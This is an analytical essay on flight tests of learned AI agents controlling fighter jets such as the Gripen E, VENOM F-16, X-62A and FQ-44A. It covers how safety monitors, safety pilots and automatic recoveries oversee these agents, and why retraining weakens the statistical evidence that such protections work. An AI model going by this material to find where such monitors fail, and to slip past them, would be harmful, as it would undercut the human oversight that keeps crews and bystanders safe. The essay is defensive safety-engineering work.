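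Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, made three flights on a Saab Gripen E between 28 May and 3 June 2025. According to Helsing (2025), it had full control of the aircraft's combat manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* (Felstead, 2025) lists sensor data, the mission plan and the rules of engagement among Centaur's inputs. Centaur also signalled when the pilot should fire simulated missiles.

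On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off command-and-control data to see how the agent coped, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025).

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* gives a different account: the first two flights took place "via a simulator", and a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third. Helsing's own statement is better evidence of what Centaur controlled. Both accounts may be correct if the simulator supplied the opponent on the first two flights and the commands the pilot followed were the cues to fire.

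Combat beyond visual range leaves a safety system more time to react than a dogfight does. Two aircraft 40 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second take 67 seconds to meet, while the closest ACE passes may have left only about one second. The Gripen flights are therefore weak evidence that Centaur can fly safely close to another aircraft.

In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had also been flying its own agents on the Gripen E. The flights had been going on for about two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). The agents have controlled the aircraft in long-range combat, and other trials covered tasks such as assessing battle damage. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, considers the agents ready for operational use and expects the Swedish armed forces to need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them.

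Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, said that the Gripen E used in the Centaur flights was not an experimental aircraft and ran the latest standard software. However, AIN describes the jet that flew Saab's agents as an early development aircraft, and Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, calls the Centaur jet a testbed. A test aircraft can run standard software, so the flights are better evidence for Saab's claim about the software than for a claim that any squadron could now fly such agents.

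### A modified F-16 and a real infrared sensor

In the United States, DARPA announced in July 2026 that an agent was controlling an F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). The aircraft is one of several F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA are converting under a programme called VENOM. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. According to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026), the first jet flew two years after the modifications began. DARPA plans to test several agents on these F-16s and then fly the aircraft in groups.

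The X-62A's Have Remy tests had used simulated missiles. In April 2026, Lockheed Martin's agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept live aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, The Aviationist reports.

Real sensors add errors to the sim-to-real gap. A passive infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not measure its distance directly. The direction to an aircraft 10 kilometres away that crosses the line of sight at 100 metres per second changes by 0.01 radians per second, the same rate as for an aircraft 20 kilometres away that crosses at 200 metres per second. Unless another sensor supplies the distance, software has to estimate it from how the direction changes as the aircraft carrying the sensor manoeuvres. An agent that overestimates the distance may come too close, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate will react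 too late.

### The first pairs of uncrewed jets

Shield AI's Hivemind software first flew a BQM-177A, an uncrewed jet that the US Navy uses as a target, in August 2025, and flew two together that December, according to Shield AI (2026). Naval Aviation News (2025) describes a separate layer of control laws that turns high-level mission commands into flight-control inputs, so Hivemind did not have to move the control surfaces itself. The F-16's own computer does much the same with an agent's requests.

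On 26 October 2026 Hivemind flew two FQ-44A Furies, uncrewed fighters built by Anduril, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The aircraft flew in formation and carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, a first for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. An AI-generated summary above the article describes a ground operator giving general instructions without steering continuously. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with a test earlier that month in which an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44A "high-level directives", according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

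### How much the agents learned and how fast they change

Centaur is a learned agent, trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Helsing's head of AI estimated that it gained the equivalent of about 50 pilot years in a few hours. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, or about 57 years of continuous flying.

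Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, found its behaviour predictable but saw some creative tactics. According to Army Recognition, the agent sometimes feinted a missile shot before engaging again. Training an agent against copies of itself can produce this tactic without anyone programming it. Once the copies have learned to turn away from a likely shot, the agent can make them turn by only appearing to shoot, without using a missile. The tactic may work less well against a human who reacts differently. It poses no particular danger to the aircraft, so a safety system does not need to prevent it.

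The other agents are harder to classify. Saab uses reinforcement learning and is also developing large language models, which it can combine with learned agents into hybrids. AIN does not report that a hybrid has flown. DARPA does not explain whether the VENOM agent learned, or how. Lockheed Martin used the same simulation engine for the X-62A intercepts as for Have Remy, so the intercept agents probably learned by reinforcement too. Shield AI combines networks with hand-written rules, and conventional rules can handle formation flying, so the Fury flight is not clear evidence that a network controlled two uncrewed fighters.

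Companies' claims about speed are often about installing an agent, not retraining it. Nilsson said that the main work of putting Centaur on the Gripen began in April 2025 and that the aircraft took off with it eight weeks later. Shield AI said that its software helped Honeywell Aerospace reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). Neither figure measures how soon a changed agent can fly again. Army Recognition reported something closer to that, that Saab and Helsing can make updates within days. Centaur's first and last flights were six days apart, so the team could have changed it in between, but neither company says that the team did.

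Saab's new computing centre should speed up training and checking. AIN reports that the centre can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period that an older system needed for 1,200. If a new version passes 1,200 random tests without a failure, its true failure rate in the simulator could still plausibly be as high as one in 400. After a billion tests without a failure, that figure falls to about one in 330 million. The extra runs can expose much rarer faults after each retraining, but not faults caused by the sim-to-real gap.

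### What separating the software protects

Saab's main argument for changing agents quickly is that the Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so engineers can install and modify an agent without affecting the certification of the flight controls. If the agent's program crashes or uses too much memory, the software that keeps the aircraft stable should continue to run.

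This separation supports two of the premises behind free retraining, that the protection is independent of the agent and that it stays the same when the agent changes. But it does not by itself stop a bad manoeuvre. Segertoft said that Centaur communicates with the flight control system. Even when that system is working correctly, it may carry out a request for a steep dive towards the sea.

DARPA says the VENOM kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the agent's commands should still pass through the proven control laws before reaching the control surfaces. It calls the arrangement "safe" and "reliable", but the only safeguard it names is the pilot's switch. It does not mention automatic trips like those on the X-62A, or say whether the aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system is active while an agent flies.

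| Aircraft | Protection described in public | Who could take over | What is known about interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with Centaur | Flight controls separate from the agent | Safety pilot | Secondhand report of no disconnects |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents | Flight controls separate from the agents | Pilot on board | General assurance only |
| F-16 with the VENOM kit | Core software unchanged | Pilot on board, with a switch | No count |
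| X-62A intercepts | Safety trips and original F-16 computer | Safety pilot | No count |
| Two FQ-44As | No details | Probably an operator on the ground | No count |

Wandt gave the most specific account, reporting that Centaur used the full flight envelope without exceeding operational limits or causing disconnects. This implies that something on the Gripen can disconnect the agent, though Saab has not published what triggers it. Army Recognition, which paraphrases Wandt, says that he flew one of the sorties. Even if his statement covers all three flights, they are too few to show that disconnects are rare. An agent that caused a disconnect on 63% of its flights would have about a 5% chance of causing none in three.

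In Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, Saab says only that "safety and control are integrated into the development process from the outset" for its own agents, and names no limit, monitor or backup manoeuvre. Saab has not given the number of flights or pilot takeovers from its two years of flying, which could have shown how often pilots took over. The 27 completed intercepts on the X-62A are also weak evidence of safety, because the count leaves out any attempts that a safety trip or the crew cut short.

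Some of the modified F-16s may also have only one pilot on board to watch the agent. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) shows an F-16C, the single-seat version, undergoing the VENOM conversion. The X-62A's two pilots can share running the test and guarding against the agent, but a lone pilot has to do both, with no second pilot to take over if the first loses consciousness under g.

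### A crash caused by the layer below

A YFQ-42, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the same programme as the Fury, crashed in April 2026. The company's president, David Alexander, traced the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. There is no evidence that learned software contributed, but the crash suggests that the lower control layers of a new aircraft should not be trusted as much as those of an F-16.

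The finding still matters for aircraft that learned agents will fly. The X-62A can fall back on a safety pilot and a proven F-16 computer. On a new uncrewed jet, the same autopilot may carry out the agent's requests in normal flight and fly the recovery when a monitor rejects them. A fault in that autopilot would then both cause the danger and defeat the protection against it. Engineers would need either a second, simpler recovery controller or strong evidence that the shared autopilot works throughout the flight envelope.

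The programme moved quickly after the crash. By the end of November 2026, the YFQ-42A had fired its first missile and the Air Force had ordered both types into production, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

### Recovery with nobody on board

Under the Have Leash plan, the aircraft would give control to its pilot by default if the trip system failed. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, so either onboard software or an operator using a radio link has to recover it.

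Remote recovery takes longer because data must reach the operator, who must understand it and send a command back. The heights below are for an upright aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that pulls out with a net acceleration of 4 g. The delays are assumptions chosen to show how much the difference matters.

| Who starts the recovery | Delay (seconds) | Height lost from a 30° dive (metres) | Height lost from a 60° dive (metres) |
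|---|---|---|---|
| Software on board | 0.2 | 238 | 839 |
| Safety pilot | 1 | 338 | 1,013 |
| Remote operator | 3 | 588 | 1,446 |

An uncrewed aircraft could make up some of this loss by pulling harder. If its structure allowed a net acceleration of 7 g, it would lose 122 metres of height in pulling out of the 30-degree dive, instead of 213. But the aircraft descends the 91 metres saved in about three quarters of a second, so even a very hard pull makes up for only a small part of the remote operator's delay.

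The radio link can also fail. If it is down 1% of the time, at least 1% of attempted remote takeovers will fail, however skilled the operator. The failure rate could be much higher, because a steep bank or roll that makes a takeover necessary may also block the signal by putting the airframe between the antenna and the ground station. In war, an enemy would also try to jam the link. The operator can therefore be a useful extra layer of protection against dangers that develop within seconds, but not the main one.

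When the aircraft loses its link, it must switch to a prepared behaviour, such as circling at a safe height or flying home. Engineers must decide how long the link can be down before this happens. With a one-second wait, brief interruptions will end many tests needlessly, but in ten seconds an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will travel 2.5 kilometres, perhaps out of its permitted airspace. Retraining can make the chosen wait unsuitable, since an agent that banks more steeply than its predecessor may lose the link more often.

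Even a correct recovery is risky when two aircraft fly together. If two jets are side by side 150 metres apart and a geofence monitor turns one towards the other at 60 degrees of bank, they could collide in about four seconds unless the second jet also turns. Each aircraft's backup manoeuvre therefore has to allow for its neighbour, and the two aircraft must not depend on a radio link to agree on which way each will turn.

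A test range can deliberately crash an uncrewed aircraft in an empty area before it leaves the range. The safety system then only has to keep the wreckage away from people, rather than recover the aircraft safely from every state. Losing an aircraft to a badly retrained agent therefore becomes mainly a matter of cost. This option does not protect the pilot of a crewed fighter flying alongside, such as the F-22 that directed the FQ-44A.

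Uncrewed fighters also have no pilot aboard to notice faults, as ACE pilots did when an agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. An operator on the ground could find the same fault in recorded data, but would have to know what to look for.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Optionally Pilot Vehicle as Means to De Risk Autonomous UAS Testing* describes a way to keep a pilot aboard as an observer during development, by testing on an aircraft that can fly with or without one. The VENOM F-16s can serve much the same purpose, since DARPA expects the work on them to support uncrewed fighters. An agent that has flown well on an F-16 would reach an uncrewed fighter with some of its faults already corrected. The uncrewed fighter's automatic recovery would still need its own flight tests, with deliberate link failures and with commands chosen to break the limits, like those the test pilot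 gave on the X-62A in 2024.

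## What the flight record shows when the agent keeps changing

None of the campaigns that flew learned agents on fighters has reported an accident. Either the agents rarely got into danger, or the safety systems reliably got them out of it. A team that retrains its agent overnight needs to know which, because retraining changes how often the agent gets into danger.

### Demands and failures on demand

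For any one agent, the risk is the product of two factors:

accidents per flight = demands per flight × chance that the protection fails on a demand

This calculation counts every failure on demand as an accident, which overstates the risk when a safety pilot could still recover the aircraft. A flight without a demand is evidence that demands are rare, but gives no direct evidence about how often the safety system fails on demand, just as years without a fire don't show that the sprinklers work.

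Engineers usually set reliability requirements for protection systems per demand (each time the system is called on to act), not per hour. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* discusses the emergency shutdown system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which was allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands. An aircraft's safety monitor also needs an hourly limit on needless interventions, because these can happen at any time.

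In the table, "none reported" means the published accounts mention no failure of the protection, though unreported failures may have occurred.

| Campaign | In command | Protection | Agent changed during campaign | Flights or tests | Demands on the protection | Failures of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna Citation, 2022–2023 | Controller that learned in flight | Pilots and engineers, with a "watchdog" | Yes, even in flight | 36 trials | Unpublished | None reported, but the controller failed in seven trials |
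| X-62A, ACE, 2022–2023 | Learned agents | Safety trips, software rules, safety pilots | Yes | 21 flights | Trips unpublished; safety switch unused in dogfights | None reported |
| X-62A, Guardrails, 2024 | Human pilot | Blending filter, backed by safety trips | No agent | 14 test points in five flights | Many, on purpose; total unpublished | None reported, but load factor overshot by fractions of a g |
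| Gripen E, Centaur, 2025 | Learned agent | Separate flight controls, safety pilot | Unpublished | Three flights | No disconnects, secondhand | None reported |
| Gripen E, Saab's agents, to 2026 | Saab's agents | Separate flight controls, pilot | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None reported |
| X-62A, Have Remy, 2025 | At least five learned agents | Safety trips, safety pilot | Yes | About six flights, over 100 test points | Unpublished | None reported |
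| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Agents, probably learned | Safety trips, safety pilot | Unpublished | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Unpublished | None reported |
| F-16 with the VENOM kit, 2026 | AI agent | Pilot with a switch | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None reported |
| Two FQ-44As, 2026 | Hivemind software | Unpublished | Unpublished | One joint flight | Unpublished | None reported |
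| F-16 fleet, Auto GCAS, since 2014 | Human pilots | Automatic pull-up | No agent | Unpublished | 11 or 12 aircraft saved; total unpublished | Unpublished |

The clearest evidence that the protections work when needed comes from the two rows where humans were flying. No fighter campaign with a learned agent has published a count of automatic interventions, although there is a secondhand report of no disconnects on the Gripen. The flight record therefore provides very little evidence of how well these protections work when a learned agent needs them.

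### What zero failures can prove

A run of flights without a failure still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of a failure, and that the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

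For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Kohler reports 21 flights for ACE, so the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13% per flight. Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points with Guardrails, which gives a limit of about 19% per test point. The real rates may be far lower. But if ACE's true accident rate were one in eight flights, the team would still have had about a 6% chance of completing all 21 safely.

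The two limits also measure different things. The ACE limit is on accidents per flight, which depend on both the agents and the protection. The Guardrails limit is closer to a limit on failure on demand, the chance that the protection fails when it is needed, because the pilot was pushing against the filter. For Have Remy, any such limit depends on the number of demands, which is unpublished. If 30 runs ended on a safety parameter and the protection worked every time, the limit would be about 10% per demand. If no runs ended that way, the flights set no limit on failure on demand.

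Assuming independence makes the results of these campaigns look stronger than they are. The 14 Guardrails test points shared five flights, one aircraft and one filter. If all the test points in a flight tended to succeed or fail together, they would count as only five trials, and the limit would rise from 19% to 45%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence approximate at best, because one decision by a safety monitor may be linked to the next.

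Flight testers also deliberately start with easy manoeuvres, which breaks the assumption that every flight is equally risky. ACE flew defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose passes, so its early flights are weak evidence about those passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes methods that do not assume independent tests, but dropping an assumption cannot strengthen the resulting claim.

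### Why more flying does not solve the problem

The same reasoning works for rates per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) quotes a stopping rule from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. In terms of hours, it becomes:

failure-free hours needed = −ln(0.05) / target rate

For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, this requires about 300,000 flight hours. One test jet flying 200 hours a year would take 1,500 years to fly them. If the 21 ACE flights lasted an hour and a half each, they total about 32 hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

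Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target ran at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. An experimental jet over a desert range does not have to meet that standard, but a flight-test campaign cannot come close to demonstrating even a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours.

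Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in a program as its faults were found and fixed. Its chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach their target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less suitable for a neural network, because it relies on a steady trend and retraining can add faults as well as remove them.

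Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one receiving a single input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A protection that seldom has to act is in some ways like the monthly program, because testers can skip the time between the events that trigger it. Butler and Finelli warn that programs with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. An aircraft also needs several seconds to fly a single pull-up, so only simulation can run such tests quickly.

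### Starting again after retraining

Each new version of an agent has few flights of its own. If the ACE flights had been split evenly among seven versions, each would have had three flights and an upper limit of 63% on its failure rate per flight. After one flight without trouble, the limit is 95%, so the flight record is almost no evidence that the version is safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that models with a constant failure rate suit an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions.

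Some evidence can carry over if engineers have good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Regulators already use similar reasoning. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, for example. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what this belief is worth. If engineers know the old system's chance of failure on demand, and are confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, then:

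worst-case expected chance of failure = 1 − c × (1 − old chance)

If the old agent has a 0.001 chance of failure and we are 90% confident that its replacement is no worse, the replacement's chance of failure could still be as high as about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 10% of doubt, because the worst case is a replacement that fails every time. A few dozen successful tests would rule out a replacement that bad.

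Littlewood and colleagues also found that it is too optimistic to use the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one, even if the new one is certain to be better. Suppose, for example, that engineers believe there is a 90% chance that the old agent is excellent and fails once in 10,000 tests, and a 10% chance that it is terrible and fails half of them. Retraining leaves an excellent agent unchanged but turns a terrible one into a mediocre one that fails once in 100 tests.

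Retraining has improved the agent but made its remaining fault harder to find, because a mediocre agent passes 100 tests 37% of the time. If the new agent then passes 100 tests, engineers who start from the old beliefs will conclude that it is almost certainly excellent, since a terrible agent could not have passed. The correct expected failure rate is about five in 10,000, five times what they would calculate.

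In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a more encouraging example, in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, and 80% confidence that the car failed in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. Under these assumptions, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less evidence, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the seasons were comparable.

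The car's software stayed the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the previous version. A higher score in simulation is not enough, because an agent can win more fights and still fly below the hard deck more often.

### When evidence about the protection can be pooled

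The flight record seems more useful for judging a protection system that stays unchanged. If the safety trips stay the same while engineers fly ten versions of an agent, the engineers can pool the demands on the trips into one record, but only if the new versions do not bring new kinds of demand.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They saved its network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same emergency-braking monitor, which used laser range measurements and no machine learning. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the runs, letting the monitor brake in the last two seconds before a crash. These are the results for two of the versions in heavy vehicle traffic:

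| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later network was 26% safer by itself, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to handle many of the hazards the monitor was good at stopping, so a larger share of the remaining hazards was too hard for the monitor.

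The formula for accidents still holds, but both factors have to come from the same agent. Combining the later network's crash rate with the monitor's performance on the earlier one predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues call the hope of assessing the two factors separately "illusory".

Their car was crude, and all five versions came from one training run. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. That proof is enough reason not to pool by default.

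The same thing could happen on an aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automatic pull-up fails once in 1,000 upright dives but once in 20 inverted ones. If 1% of the dives that trigger it are inverted, it fails in about 0.15% of all the dives that trigger it. A retrained agent triggers the pull-up half as often, but half of those dives are inverted. The pull-up now fails 2.55% of the time, and accidents become almost nine times as frequent. A team that pooled the two agents' records would miss most of the change.

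A safer approach is to sort demands by features such as attitude, speed and the limit involved, and pool records only within each type. If all the new agent's demands are of familiar types, engineers can weight each type's old failure rate by its share of the new demands. They can't do this for a type that has never occurred, because there is no record of it.

Sorting events by type requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad show that counting failures without distinguishing their types can make even deliberately cautious claims dangerously optimistic. In their driving example, a useful log includes the software version, the full sensor inputs and the operating conditions. A count of safety trips alone would not show whether a retrained agent had placed new kinds of demand on the safety system.

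Engineers may not even know whether a demand was genuine. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. After an automatic pull-up, engineers would have to simulate what the agent would have done without it. Otherwise, a protection that acts needlessly could build up an impressive record of "successes" on flights that were never in real danger.

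### Provoking demands on purpose

Flight testers can create demands on a safety system instead of waiting for them. The Guardrails pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits, and Collins Aerospace used fault injection, testing its taxiing monitor with badly trained networks.

Engineers can use physics to draw conclusions about many cases from one such test. If an aircraft recovers from a 60-degree dive, it should also recover from a 30-degree dive at the same speed and height, because the shallower dive needs less room. The 3/n limit doesn't include this kind of knowledge, since it is calculated as if each test were an independent random sample. Engineers who understand which cases are hardest can therefore justify more confidence than the number of tests alone would support.

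Testers have to identify the hardest cases correctly. Terrosi and colleagues note that conditions that are harder for the controller may not be harder for the monitor. A shallow dive with a wrong height reading could be more dangerous than a steep dive with good data, so testers also need to inject sensor faults and delays.

Even many deliberate tests leave the other factor in the formula unknown. A test pilot's attacks are evidence of how well the filter handles those attacks, but not of how often a retrained agent will need it or from what states. Engineers can estimate this by preventing a protection from acting and recording when it would have acted. Hobbs and colleagues describe Have Raider, an earlier formation-flying test on the same jet, which used the jet's automatic air-collision system in this way while the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions.

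Meeting a standard like Sizewell B's takes about 3,000 failure-free demands. At six provoked demands per flight, that would take 500 flights, whereas a simulator can run all 3,000 demands overnight. But if the protection and the simulator share the same mistaken model of the aircraft, the protection will pass every run. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) offers a method for reasoning about how well simulated and real test results agree, but describes it as only a first step.

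A practical compromise is to test the protection in simulation from the states each new agent reaches, then fly a sample of the hardest cases to check the simulator. Sixty provoked demands in flight without a failure would support an upper limit of about 5% on the chance of failure on similar demands. That would take ten flights at six demands each, which a normal test campaign could accommodate. If the next version of the agent reached new states, the team would have to test the protection from those states too.
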